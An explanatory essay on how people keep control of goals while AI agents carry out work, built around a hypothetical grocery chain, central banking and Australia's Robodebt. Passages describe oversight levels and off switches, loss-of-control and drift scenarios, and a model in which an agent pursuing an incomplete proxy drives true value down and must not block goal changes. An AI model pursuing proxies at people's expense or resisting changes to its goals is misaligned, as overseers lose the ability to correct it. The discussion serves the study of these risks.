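# Setting the goals while machines do the work: human control in automated economies

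## What it means to control goals but not the work

When firms, markets and public bodies hand work to machines, people usually choose what the organisation should achieve and which limits it must respect, while software makes most of the choices about how to get there. Similar divisions existed long before the software did. A legislature gives a central bank an inflation target and leaves interest rates to the bank, and shareholders elect directors who then run the company. The subject has become more pressing as developers build AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as buying or pricing, with little step-by-step instruction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. That instruction sets the target, the deadline and the starting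 sum, and leaves almost everything else to the agent.

In a hypothetical grocery chain with 200 stores, AI agents place 10,000 purchase orders a day, worth about $2.5 million in total. The average order is for $250 of goods such as lettuce, nappies or frozen peas. Ten of the 10,000 are seriously wrong, for example an order of cream for a store with a broken chiller, or ten times the usual number of pumpkins in November. Managers at head office place no orders themselves. They set a margin target and write rules, including a cap on the size of any single order and a ban on suppliers that have failed a safety inspection.

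An objective, or goal, is the result that someone tells a system to bring about, which here is the margin. A rule, or limit, is a restriction that holds whatever the objective, so the cap on order size applies even on a day when breaking it would raise the margin. Execution means making and carrying out all the remaining choices about how to reach the objective, such as which supplier to use, how many cases to order and on which day. The principal is the person or body for whom the agents work and whose goals ought to count. The managers are the software's principal, though they in turn work for shareholders. Whether something is a goal or a means depends on one's level in this hierarchy, so the margin is a goal for the buying department but a means for an owner who wants the firm to survive the decade.

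### Approval and supervision

Managers who no longer place orders themselves can still approve or supervise them. Under approval, an order waits until a person agrees to it. Under supervision, the order goes out at once while a person watches and can step in. Engineers often call these arrangements human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, and the European Commission lists both as approaches to oversight in the summary of its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. If the person is distracted, a needed order may be delayed under approval, while a mistaken one may go through under supervision.

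*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for undersea equipment under remote control. It adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts the approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a sign-off, on conditions that the user may set beforehand. The observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An approver at the grocery chain might see 200 orders out of 10,000, and Feng and colleagues list how to keep such approvals meaningful as an open question. Besides an off switch, a supervisor at the chain would need the power to cancel one order without stopping all buying for 200 stores.

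### Control as setting and getting goals

Someone can be in or on the loop without controlling anything. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing about losing control of AI never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. They exclude results that would come about anyway, such as the sunrise, and results that chance decides, such as a lottery win. Under the first exclusion, if wholesale prices fall and every grocer's margin rises, the grocery chain's managers hit their target without having controlled it.

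The definition does not require controlling the individual steps. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. A delivery company sets routes and schedules and influences its drivers' choices through constraints and bonuses, but the drivers decide how to drive the trucks and unload the parcels. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. By the same reasoning, the grocery managers could control the margin without knowing what any one store ordered this morning. Whether they do depends on four requirements.

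The people in control must be able to reset goals as well as set them. Suppose a storm closes the main warehouse. The margin target now conflicts with the firm's wider interest, so somebody has to suspend it and tell the agents to keep water and baby formula on the shelves at almost any cost. Chin and colleagues describe a hierarchy with day-to-day goals at the bottom and long-term ones above, in which failing to reset a low goal can defeat a higher one. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport, for example, misses the flight and then loses the holiday. A board of managers that cannot agree on a new target fails in the same way, even if every agent works perfectly.

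The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the chain has two. The agents read sales and stock data, decide what to order and place the orders. The managers read reports on the agents, form a judgement, and change a target or a rule. Sensing can go wrong in the agents' loop because till data record only what shoppers bought. When a shelf is empty, an agent that relies on till data may treat the shortage as a lack of demand and order even less. In the managers' loop, delay is the more likely problem, since a quarterly margin report arrives after the agents have placed some 900,000 orders.

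A loop can run smoothly and still lack the capacity to handle its surroundings. The capacity requirement comes from the cybernetician Ashby, whose law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a system must have enough responses to counteract the disturbances it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues add that only the capacity a system will actually use counts. The chain may have forty dairies within reach, but if its rules allow orders from only two, a strike at both will empty its fridges.

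The remaining requirement is alignment, which means that the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole and must not conflict with one another. If one agent orders less fresh fish to cut waste while another, in charge of promotions, advertises it, each does well by its own measure but shoppers find a bare counter. The managers can write more rules to prevent such clashes, but each rule may also take away a response they will need later, so there is often a tradeoff between alignment and capacity.

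The definition's weakness is the word "reliably". Chin and colleagues deliberately leave its meaning to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so managers could declare themselves in control simply by tolerating more failure. Ten bad orders in 10,000 is a success rate of 99.9%, which sounds reliable, but even one of those ten could make customers ill.

### Who decides when the boss does not know

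The managers may meet all four requirements and still make very few of the decisions issued in their names. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this gap. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders have limited control over the board, executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In the model, the gap arises because a boss who can always overrule a subordinate will hold back if he knows far more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

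In the model a principal and an agent face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. Some would do real damage, so nobody picks blind. The principal learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent learns them with probability *e*, and for each of them a higher probability costs more effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because a refusal would leave her with nothing and a choice of her own might turn out worse. The agent in effect decides with probability

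(1 − *E*)*e*.

If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

Now suppose a grocery manager has formal authority over all 10,000 of the day's orders but understands only 5% of the proposals, so that *E* = 0.05. Reviewing those 500 orders at a minute each already takes more than eight hours. If the agents have the information they need for 90% of orders, they decide (1 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.855 of the total, or 8,550 orders. The manager decides 500, and the other 950 lapse, at least in the model. If the agents are always informed, their share rises to 95%. If the 500 orders the manager understands are a random sample, she will come across one of the ten seriously wrong orders about every other day.

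This need not be bad for her. Let *B* be her gain from her own favourite project and α*B* her expected gain from the agent's favourite, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

This comes to about 0.86*B* when α is 0.95 and about 0.48*B* when α is 0.5. She has equally little real authority in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how well the agents' choices happen to suit her.

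The same equations show why she would let *E* stay low. The gain from a small increase in *E* is (1 − *e*α)*B*, which shrinks as the agents become better informed and closer to her interests. It falls from 0.55*B* at *e* = 0.9 and α = 0.5 to about 0.06*B* at *e* = 0.99 and α = 0.95. A manager with excellent agents therefore has good reason to stop reading their proposals. But the model assumes she knows α, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that the owner of an AI agent would. They argue that designers cannot write down a complete reward, just as parties cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising, even when it is clearly optimising something.

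Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, and part of their argument may not apply to software. A person whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to investigate, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, which makes their promise not to interfere credible. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can, ostensibly, design an AI agent's rewards so that it does not shirk. If developers succeed, the grocery chain loses no initiative when its managers read more orders, and only the time and effort this takes limit how many they read.

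An uninformed principal has somewhat more control than the formula suggests. In the basic model she approves whatever the agent proposes, because nothing he would propose leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole drop that assumption in a footnote. If one of the possible proposals would lose her money, and the agent can supply evidence she can check, she can withhold approval until he has ruled that proposal out. For example, a manager who cannot judge an order for 400 cases of yoghurt can still ask for the stock count and the expiry dates. Aghion and Tirole also sketch a case close to supervision, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse him afterwards at a cost. She then steps in only when the loss is larger than the cost of reversal, so she would let an order that wastes $40 stand if cancelling the delivery cost $60.

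Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI advice: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park also considers the vendor, who has not yet appeared in the grocery calculation. The vendor's alignment training, which tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty, sets limits that a customer cannot relax with better prompts. Park gave 20 two-option decisions to versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason. For commercial models, whose training is proprietary, Park's evidence is indirect. Still, if the finding holds, some of what the grocery managers take to be their own objective will have come from the vendor's training.

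### Two claims about what is left

People who accept all this draw opposite conclusions from it. Some hold that controlling the goals is what matters. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses an Asilomar AI Principle under which people decide whether and on what terms machines may make decisions in pursuit of "human-chosen objectives". Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed, gives the example of a walking robot whose controller does not decide where each foot lands and has no reason to mind, having chosen to leave those decisions to the machine. The grocery arithmetic gives this view some support, since a manager with a high α gets most of what she wants while deciding almost nothing. Chin and colleagues go further, citing the philosopher Di Nucci for the idea that giving up control at a lower level can be the way to keep it at a higher one.

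Others argue that control over goals means little once machines do the work. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told Conn that people had in many ways already surrendered control to machines, because nobody can react fast enough to intervene in algorithmic trading or keep thousands of variables in mind. He said people accept this as long as the decisions are good and want to step in only where the machine's decisions differ from their own, but working out where they differ is the unsolved problem. Greene shares part of this worry, noting that an employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they must not break the law or spend all the company's money. Greene asks how one can delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything. Kulveit and colleagues, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, argue that economies, cultures and states could each drift away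 from human preferences under their own incentives, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

Both camps could accept the figures for the manager who understands 5% of her orders, but they disagree about α. Control of goals is enough only if α is high and stays high, and someone notices when it falls. Sceptics fear that noticing a fall takes knowledge people gain by doing the work, and that a chain whose managers have not placed an order in ten years will employ nobody who has it.

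## Choosing which decisions people keep

Central banking is the best-tested example of keeping control of a goal while delegating the work. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence can choose what monetary policy is for, and might decide that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence can choose how to pursue its goal, usually by raising or lowering a short-term interest rate. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its goals. A central bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind, apart from a few technical choices.

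Debelle and Fischer wanted elected governments to set the goal and central banks to choose the means and answer for the results. To support this, they compared inflation in 17 industrialised countries. Inflation tended to be lower where the law gave the bank a goal of monetary stability, and where the bank could set interest rates and did not have to finance the government. Rules about who appointed the governor made no significant difference. This evidence is weak, though. In the regression that includes both the legal goal and the bank's control of its instruments, inflation is about 2.3 percentage points lower in countries with such a goal, but the standard error is 1.6 points, so the true difference could well be zero. Countries whose voters hate inflation may also be the ones that create independent central banks. Fischer acknowledged in *Central bank independence* (2015) that later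 studies disagreed about whether independence causes low inflation.

Debelle and Fischer argued against letting the central bank choose its own goal, citing Germany, whose Bundesbank was among the most independent in the world. Germany had generally lost more output in recessions for each percentage point of inflation removed than the United States had. They concluded that central bankers who answer to nobody are likely to care too much about inflation and too little about the output lost in reducing it.

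### The Bank of England since 1997

Britain adopted much the same division in 1997, when a new government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, must define price stability at least once a year, and since 2003 the definition has been consumer price inflation of 2%. A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, appoints four of its members. A Treasury observer may attend and speak but has no vote, according to the Bank's summary of the Act. The Bank must publish minutes that record how each member voted.

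If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor, and another three months later if it is still that far off. According to *HMT open letters*, HM Treasury's online collection of the correspondence, the Governor has to explain why inflation moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, and how the committee has traded off inflation against output. The Bank of England (2026) sent such a letter in April 2026 because inflation had reached 3.3% in March. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), has the same date, so the exchange probably does more to record the reasons than to test them.

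The government can also take the decision back in extreme economic circumstances, when the Treasury may direct monetary policy by order after consulting the Governor. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting parliamentary recesses, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and it expires after three months in any case. Debelle and Fischer describe economist Susanne Lohmann's model, in which a government can overrule its central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the model the government never overrules the bank, but the threat makes the bank respond more vigorously to large shocks.

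Inflation stayed fairly close to target for most of the next two decades. It then rose from 0.7% at the start of 2021 to 11.1% in October 2022, a 41-year high, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023). The Bank raised interest rates 14 times in a row, to 5.25% in August 2023, as The Week's *Interest rates rise to 5.25% for first time in 15 years* reported. Inflation was back at 2.0% in May 2024, and The Independent's *UK interest rates* noted that it had last been at target in July 2021.

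The Lords committee blamed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine for part of the rise, but it also found errors in monetary policy, including too much reliance on inadequate forecasting models. Bernanke (2024), a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, found in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that the Bank's accuracy had worsened about as much as that of six other central banks and of other British forecasters. But some of the Bank's key software was out of date, and staff were so busy producing the current forecast that they had neglected to maintain the models behind it. The required contents of an open letter would not have revealed these problems to the Chancellor.

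Before the pandemic, the share of the public satisfied with how the Bank of England set interest rates exceeded the dissatisfied share by about 30 percentage points. By August 2023, the dissatisfied share was larger by 21 points. The Lords committee warned of a "democratic deficit" and proposed that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years, but it wanted the Bank to stay independent. The inflation target stayed at 2% throughout. Inflation is now above it again. The Bank's *Why have interest rates gone up in the UK?* (2026) reports a rate of 3.5% in September 2026 and forecasts about 5% by mid-2027, after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices.

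It is hard to know how much central bank independence contributed to the good years. In a 2017 speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle defended the arrangement but admitted that nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and that China's entry into the world economy also held prices down. Britain's experience is better evidence that this kind of delegation can survive badly missing its target than that it prevents such misses.

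Several features of the arrangement helped it survive. The goal is a single number, and a separate statistics office measures it. The committee sets rates about eight times a year, so outsiders have time to study each decision, and many economists can judge the reasons given for it. The committee can reverse a mistaken rate rise at its next meeting, although it cannot undo the effects of the weeks in between. The grocery chain's margin is also a single number, but the chain measures it itself, its agents make 10,000 decisions a day, and nobody outside the firm studies them.

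Even the Bank chooses part of its own goal. Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, describe the committee's task, in its simplest form, as keeping the following sum as small as possible:

(π − π\*)² + λ(*y* − *y*\*)²

Here π is inflation, π\* is the target, *y* is output, and *y*\* is potential output, roughly what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The weight λ measures how much the policymaker cares about steady output relative to steady inflation. Suppose that higher energy prices add four points to inflation, and that each 1% of output below potential lowers inflation by one point. If λ is 1, the best available result is inflation two points above target and output 2% below potential. If λ is one third, it is inflation one point above target and output 3% below potential. The government's remit does not specify λ. Harrison and Waldron,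 who work at the Bank, call the remit an incomplete contract and point to the open letters as a way to expose the committee's implied choice of λ to public scrutiny.

### Whether ends and means come apart

Choosing λ means deciding how much output to give up to bring inflation down faster, which sounds like a question for politicians. People have argued for well over a century about whether anyone can keep such questions away from officials. Woodrow Wilson, then a professor and later the US president, argued in *The Study of Administration* (1887) that administrative questions are not political ones, and that politics should set the tasks of administration and otherwise leave it alone. Wilson wanted politicians to stop handing out government jobs as political rewards. He also thought that Americans could copy efficient methods from European monarchies without copying their aims, just as someone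 could learn a murderer's way of sharpening a knife without sharing his intention to kill. He still expected administrators to have a will of their own in choosing means, and he admitted that any line between administration and the rest of government would wander "up hill and down dale".

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon distinguished two kinds of premises within each decision: factual premises, which evidence could show to be false, and value premises, which it could not. When a grocery buyer orders extra cream because strawberries sell well in hot weather, the link between weather and sales is a factual premise. The buyer's willingness to throw some cream away so that no shopper goes without is a value premise. Simon thought that, as far as possible, elected bodies should settle questions of value and administrators should settle questions of fact. But he knew that most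 real decisions involve both, and he wanted administrators to be answerable for the value judgements they could not avoid.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that no such allocation could last under central planning. Voters may agree that the state should plan for the general welfare without agreeing on what that is. But planners must decide how many pigs farmers will raise and how many buses will run, and the goal of "general welfare" does not determine these numbers. They therefore have to decide whose needs come first, and in doing so they choose the ends. Hayek compared the voters to people who commit to travelling together without agreeing where to go, and who may end up on a journey that most of them do not want.

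One reply is to state the goal more precisely, so the planner has less to choose. The 2% inflation target did this, and a single parameter, λ, can express what it left open. Financial stability, which many central banks must also protect, is closer to the case Hayek described. Debelle observed that people have mostly defined it by what it is not, and he asked who should define it better and how much freedom central banks should have in pursuing it. A margin target is as precise as an inflation target, but it doesn't settle whether a store should stock gluten-free bread for six regular customers at a small loss. An agent that drops the bread is making a choice about whom the store serves, without having been asked to.

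Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, doubted that people have a complete set of goals to state. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy who tries to list and then rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings. Lindblom argued that the administrator will fail because people learn how much of one value they would give up for another only when they compare particular policies. If so, principals who never see particular choices gradually know less about their own goals. The grocery managers may not discover that they care about those six customers until they see the order that drops the bread.

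### What people add when they carry out orders

Subordinates also limit what their superiors can do. Chester Barnard, a telephone company executive, wrote in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that people obey without question only orders that fall within a "zone of indifference". They object to other orders, stall or refuse. Simon built a similar idea into his theory. An organisation staffed by people therefore has unwritten limits on what its leaders can have done, while an AI agent has such limits only if its developer or user has put them there.

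Australia learned how much such people had been doing when it removed them from most of its process for identifying welfare overpayments. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds totals for the year. Before 2015, when the two sets of records disagreed, a government officer would usually review the file, ask the person for an explanation and, if necessary, get payslips from the employer before working out whether the person had been overpaid. Officers handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. The scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt automated most of this work. Software sent people letters asking them to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply or could not produce the records, it generally spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. At one stage the department was sending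 about 20,000 letters a week.

Averaging fails for anyone whose income is uneven. For example, a woman might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe back money she was entitled to. She might have needed payslips from several years earlier to prove otherwise.

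In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement between the government and those affected. He put the unlawful debts at no less than about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid back A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its *Report* (2023).

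In the Royal Commission's account, the software did what officials had told it to do, and people noticed the problem early. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would be inconsistent with existing law. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals overturned debts based on averaging, and the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed its practice. Colleen Taylor, an officer who had done the checks by hand, took her concerns to the head of the department in early 2017, but averaging continued until late 2019.

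Once letters went out without an officer's involvement, staff could still notice problems and object, but a single officer's refusal no longer stopped very much. Under the old process, someone normally looked at a discrepancy before it became a debt, and an officer without payslips could decline to go further. That process had flaws, since officers sometimes resorted to averaging when they could find nothing better, but its slowness also limited the damage a bad policy could do in a year.

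The grocery chain's ten bad orders a day raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A human buyer might have known that one store's chiller was broken, or seen that the pumpkin order was absurd. If the chain no longer employs buyers, the store manager who sees the cream arrive needs to be able to tell someone with the power to stop the next delivery.

### How people and machines divide decisions now

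Coding provides the largest body of evidence on how people divide decisions with AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It labelled each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished) or execution (matters such as which files to change or which commands to run), and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions for each user instruction.

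The averages fit only loosely with the idea that people choose the goals and machines choose the means, because picking an approach is usually a choice of means, and Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions. The averages also give trivial and momentous decisions equal weight. Anthropic compared its labels with automatic records of activity and with the judgements of a stronger model, which agreed in the majority of sessions. Many sessions are too long and complex for people to label easily as a check. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which the agent works without a person in the conversation. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and people are likely to decide least there, so their share of planning across all uses of the product is probably below 70%.

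Some of Anthropic's results bear on the sceptics' fear that people who stop doing the work will lose the ability to judge it. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and catches the case the script gets wrong.

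Similarly, a grocery manager could direct the agents well by knowing groceries, without knowing how the ordering software works. The study's comparison is imperfect, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse, which may depend on how well the session was going. The accountant also presumably learned the rules by reconciling accounts, and the study cannot show where future accountants will learn them if agents do that work.

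AI companies also say that people direct the companies' research, although machines do a growing share of it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported the same month that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Anthropic, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and neither company's figures have been independently checked. Even if the figures are right, people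 who set priorities from summaries written by AI agents may have little real authority.

### Sorting the grocery chain's decisions

The grocery chain's managers have to choose which decisions to keep. They can start by describing each decision narrowly. "Buying" is too broad to sort, but "how many cases of lettuce one store gets tomorrow" is narrow enough to examine. For each decision, they then consider whether values conflict, whether anyone can measure the result, whether the chain can reverse the decision, and how much is at stake.

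Under Simon's distinction, a decision involves a conflict of values if two well-informed people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about what to do. People should make these decisions, but they can often settle a conflict once and write a rule for the agents to apply, instead of deciding every case.

A result is measurable here if someone other than the decision-maker can tell afterwards whether the decision was right, using information that the agent did not produce. If nobody can, the managers should keep the decision until they find a way to check it. Reversibility depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake as well as on what it costs to undo. An order that the chain can cancel until six in the evening is irreversible in practice if nobody looks at it until the next morning.

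The managers should add up the stakes across all the times the agents make the same decision. If the agents order 2% too much of everything, the average order is only $5 too large, which is too little to justify holding it up. Over 10,000 orders a day, the excess comes to $50,000. A person checking single orders would hardly notice it, so the managers would do better to look for it in the totals.

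When values do not conflict and the result is measurable, the agents can make any decision that is easy to correct. If a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, a person should approve the action first. Here is how these rules apply to six of the chain's decisions.

| Decision | Do values conflict? | Can someone else tell if it was right? | Can the chain reverse it? | What is at stake? | Who decides |
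|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of lettuce for one store tomorrow | Hardly | Yes, from waste and empty shelves | The next order corrects it | About $250 | Agent |
| Ten times the usual pumpkins for a store | Hardly | Yes, within weeks | Only until the truck leaves | $2,500, or $500,000 if all 200 stores do it | Agent proposes, a person approves |
| Taking a suspect yoghurt off sale | Little | Yes, from a laboratory test | Yes, but nobody can undo an illness | Customers' health | Agent may stop sales, only a person may restart them |
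| Dropping a small dairy that depends on the chain | Yes | Partly | Perhaps not, as the dairy may close | The dairy's survival | People |
| Sharing out baby formula after a storm | Yes | Poorly, as tills do not record who went without | No | Infants' food | People write the rationing rule, agents apply it |
| Raising the margin target | Yes | The margin, yes; the cost to shoppers, less so | Yes, but some 900,000 orders may go out before the first quarterly report | The whole business | People |

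The yoghurt decision is reversible in only one direction. Halting sales needlessly loses a few days' revenue, but delaying a necessary halt could put someone in hospital, so it makes sense to let the agent act alone when it is being cautious. The managers would have to choose a limit on baby formula, such as two tins per customer, before the storm arrives, because they will not have time to argue about fairness while the shelves empty. It is harder to make sure that the managers really make the decision about the dairy. An agent can prepare the figures for their meeting, but if it presents only the price comparison, they may sign a decision that the agent has in effect already made.

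Robodebt would have done badly on all these counts. Averaged income could not show whether a debt was real, the stakes for someone on benefits were high, a refund years later did not undo the distress, and saving public money clearly conflicted with sparing people false accusations. But the officials sorting the decisions would have worked in the same departments that had set aside the 2014 legal advice. The grocery managers, too, will be tempted to call a decision reversible because leaving it to a person would mean hiring another buyer. It would help if someone who gains nothing from the savings, such as a food-safety officer, could object to how a decision has been sorted.

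The answers also change over time. Switching between two suppliers of frozen peas is an easy decision to leave to an agent as long as the chain can switch back. If losing the chain's orders would put one supplier out of business, a person should decide before the agent switches.

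## Writing the goal and finding what it leaves out

Once the grocery managers have decided which orders to leave to the agents, they have to say what the orders should achieve. Suppose they write, "Earn a margin of at least 30% on fresh food." A computer can check that figure every night. But the managers also care about freshness, empty shelves, the small dairy that depends on the chain and the six customers who buy gluten-free bread, and the instruction omits all of these. The margin is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants.

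### Why nobody can write a complete goal

Lawyers and economists faced this problem before programmers did. A "complete contingent contract" would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that contracts between people are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily so, and argue that the goals people give to AI systems have the same defect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare the causes. Both the parties to a contract and the designers of AI systems make mistakes. Contract terms that cannot be enforced correspond to things people value that cannot easily be measured, and the effort of thinking of everything and writing it down corresponds to limited engineering time.

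The number of possible situations doubles with each yes-or-no circumstance that could affect a lettuce order, such as a broken chiller, a closed road or a local festival. Ten such circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and thirty in more than a billion. A manager writing one instruction per second would need 34 years to write one for every combination of thirty circumstances.

Contracts between people work anyway because law and custom fill many of the gaps. A new buyer told to raise the margin would not put fresh labels on old fish, even if nobody had mentioned labels. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to find out how an AI system could use law and custom to fill the gaps in its instructions, as people do.

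### Why the measured part crowds out the rest

An agent may start to neglect things that its goal leaves out. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why a worker might do this. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task means the worker gives up more by spending time on the others, so effort shifts towards the measured task. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, have a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to strongly reward the measurable part of the job. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work as a precedent for the problem of specifying rewards for AI.

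An AI agent does not get tired, but the grocery chain's money, shelf space and delivery slots are still limited. Paying for faster trucks keeps the lettuce fresher but reduces the profit margin. The flat wage is also harder to copy for an AI agent. It works for a human buyer who takes some pride in good lettuce, but an agent's other motives, if it has any, come from its training.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked how bad the result can get. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world but can mention only some of them to a machine. The machine then improves the attributes in its proxy for as long as it can. Here is a small example of the same kind. The chain has 100 units of resources and spends *a* of them on margin and *b* on freshness, so *a* + *b* = 100. The true value to the managers is

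ln *a* + ln *b*,

where the logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*.

| Margin (*a*), which is also the proxy | Freshness (*b*) | True value | Where one more unit does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 | Margin, by a factor of 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | Equal |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 | Freshness, by a factor of 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | Freshness, by a factor of 99 |

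At first, pursuing the incomplete goal raises true value, because the chain had been neglecting its margin. True value peaks at 50/50 and returns to its starting level at 80/20. As *b* approaches zero, it falls without limit. A manager who looked only at the margin would see steady improvement throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one and certain conditions hold. More of every attribute must be better for the person, and the attributes must compete for limited resources. The machine must keep going until the proxy is as high as possible. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, for example because each attribute brings diminishing benefits while using at least some minimum of resources. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall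 far enough. Under these conditions, the machine eventually pushes true value below any given level.

These conditions are strong, and the theorem does not predict how soon the damage comes. In the example, if food law kept freshness at 10 or above, true value could not fall below 6.80. A real grocery margin also depends on freshness in the long run, because shoppers who keep finding brown lettuce go elsewhere. But they may take months to leave, and the margin can look excellent in the meantime.

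### When to revise the goal

One remedy in the paper is to stop the machine from affecting anything left out of its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is difficult when the list of omissions is long and mostly unknown. Their other remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. At each review, the person works out which attributes would gain the most from a little more of the limited resources and puts those in the goal. In the example, the managers would tell the agents to pursue margin at 20/80, stop at 50/50, and pursue freshness at 90/10.

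This guarantees an improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources, meaning it gives up freshness only in exchange for margin. If it can destroy a lot of freshness for a tiny gain in margin, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off immediately. The machine must also move slowly compared with the time between reviews and must not prevent people from changing its goal.

The managers can use the need for slow movement to time their reviews. Suppose the agents shift one unit a week from freshness to margin, starting at 20/80, and the managers review the goal every 13 weeks. They will find 33/67, then 46/54, then 59/41. At the third review, true value is 7.79 and almost nothing has been lost. If the agents shift five units a week, the managers will find 85/15 at their first review, and true value will already have fallen to 7.15, lower than before the agents started. The timing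 of reviews should therefore depend on how fast the agents change the business, not on the accounting calendar. Unlike the person in the model, who can see every attribute, grocery managers with till data also have to measure freshness separately.

### What agents did with a goal and some money

The theory assumes that a machine pursues its goal relentlessly. When companies gave AI agents small businesses to run in 2025, the agents often failed in another way. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

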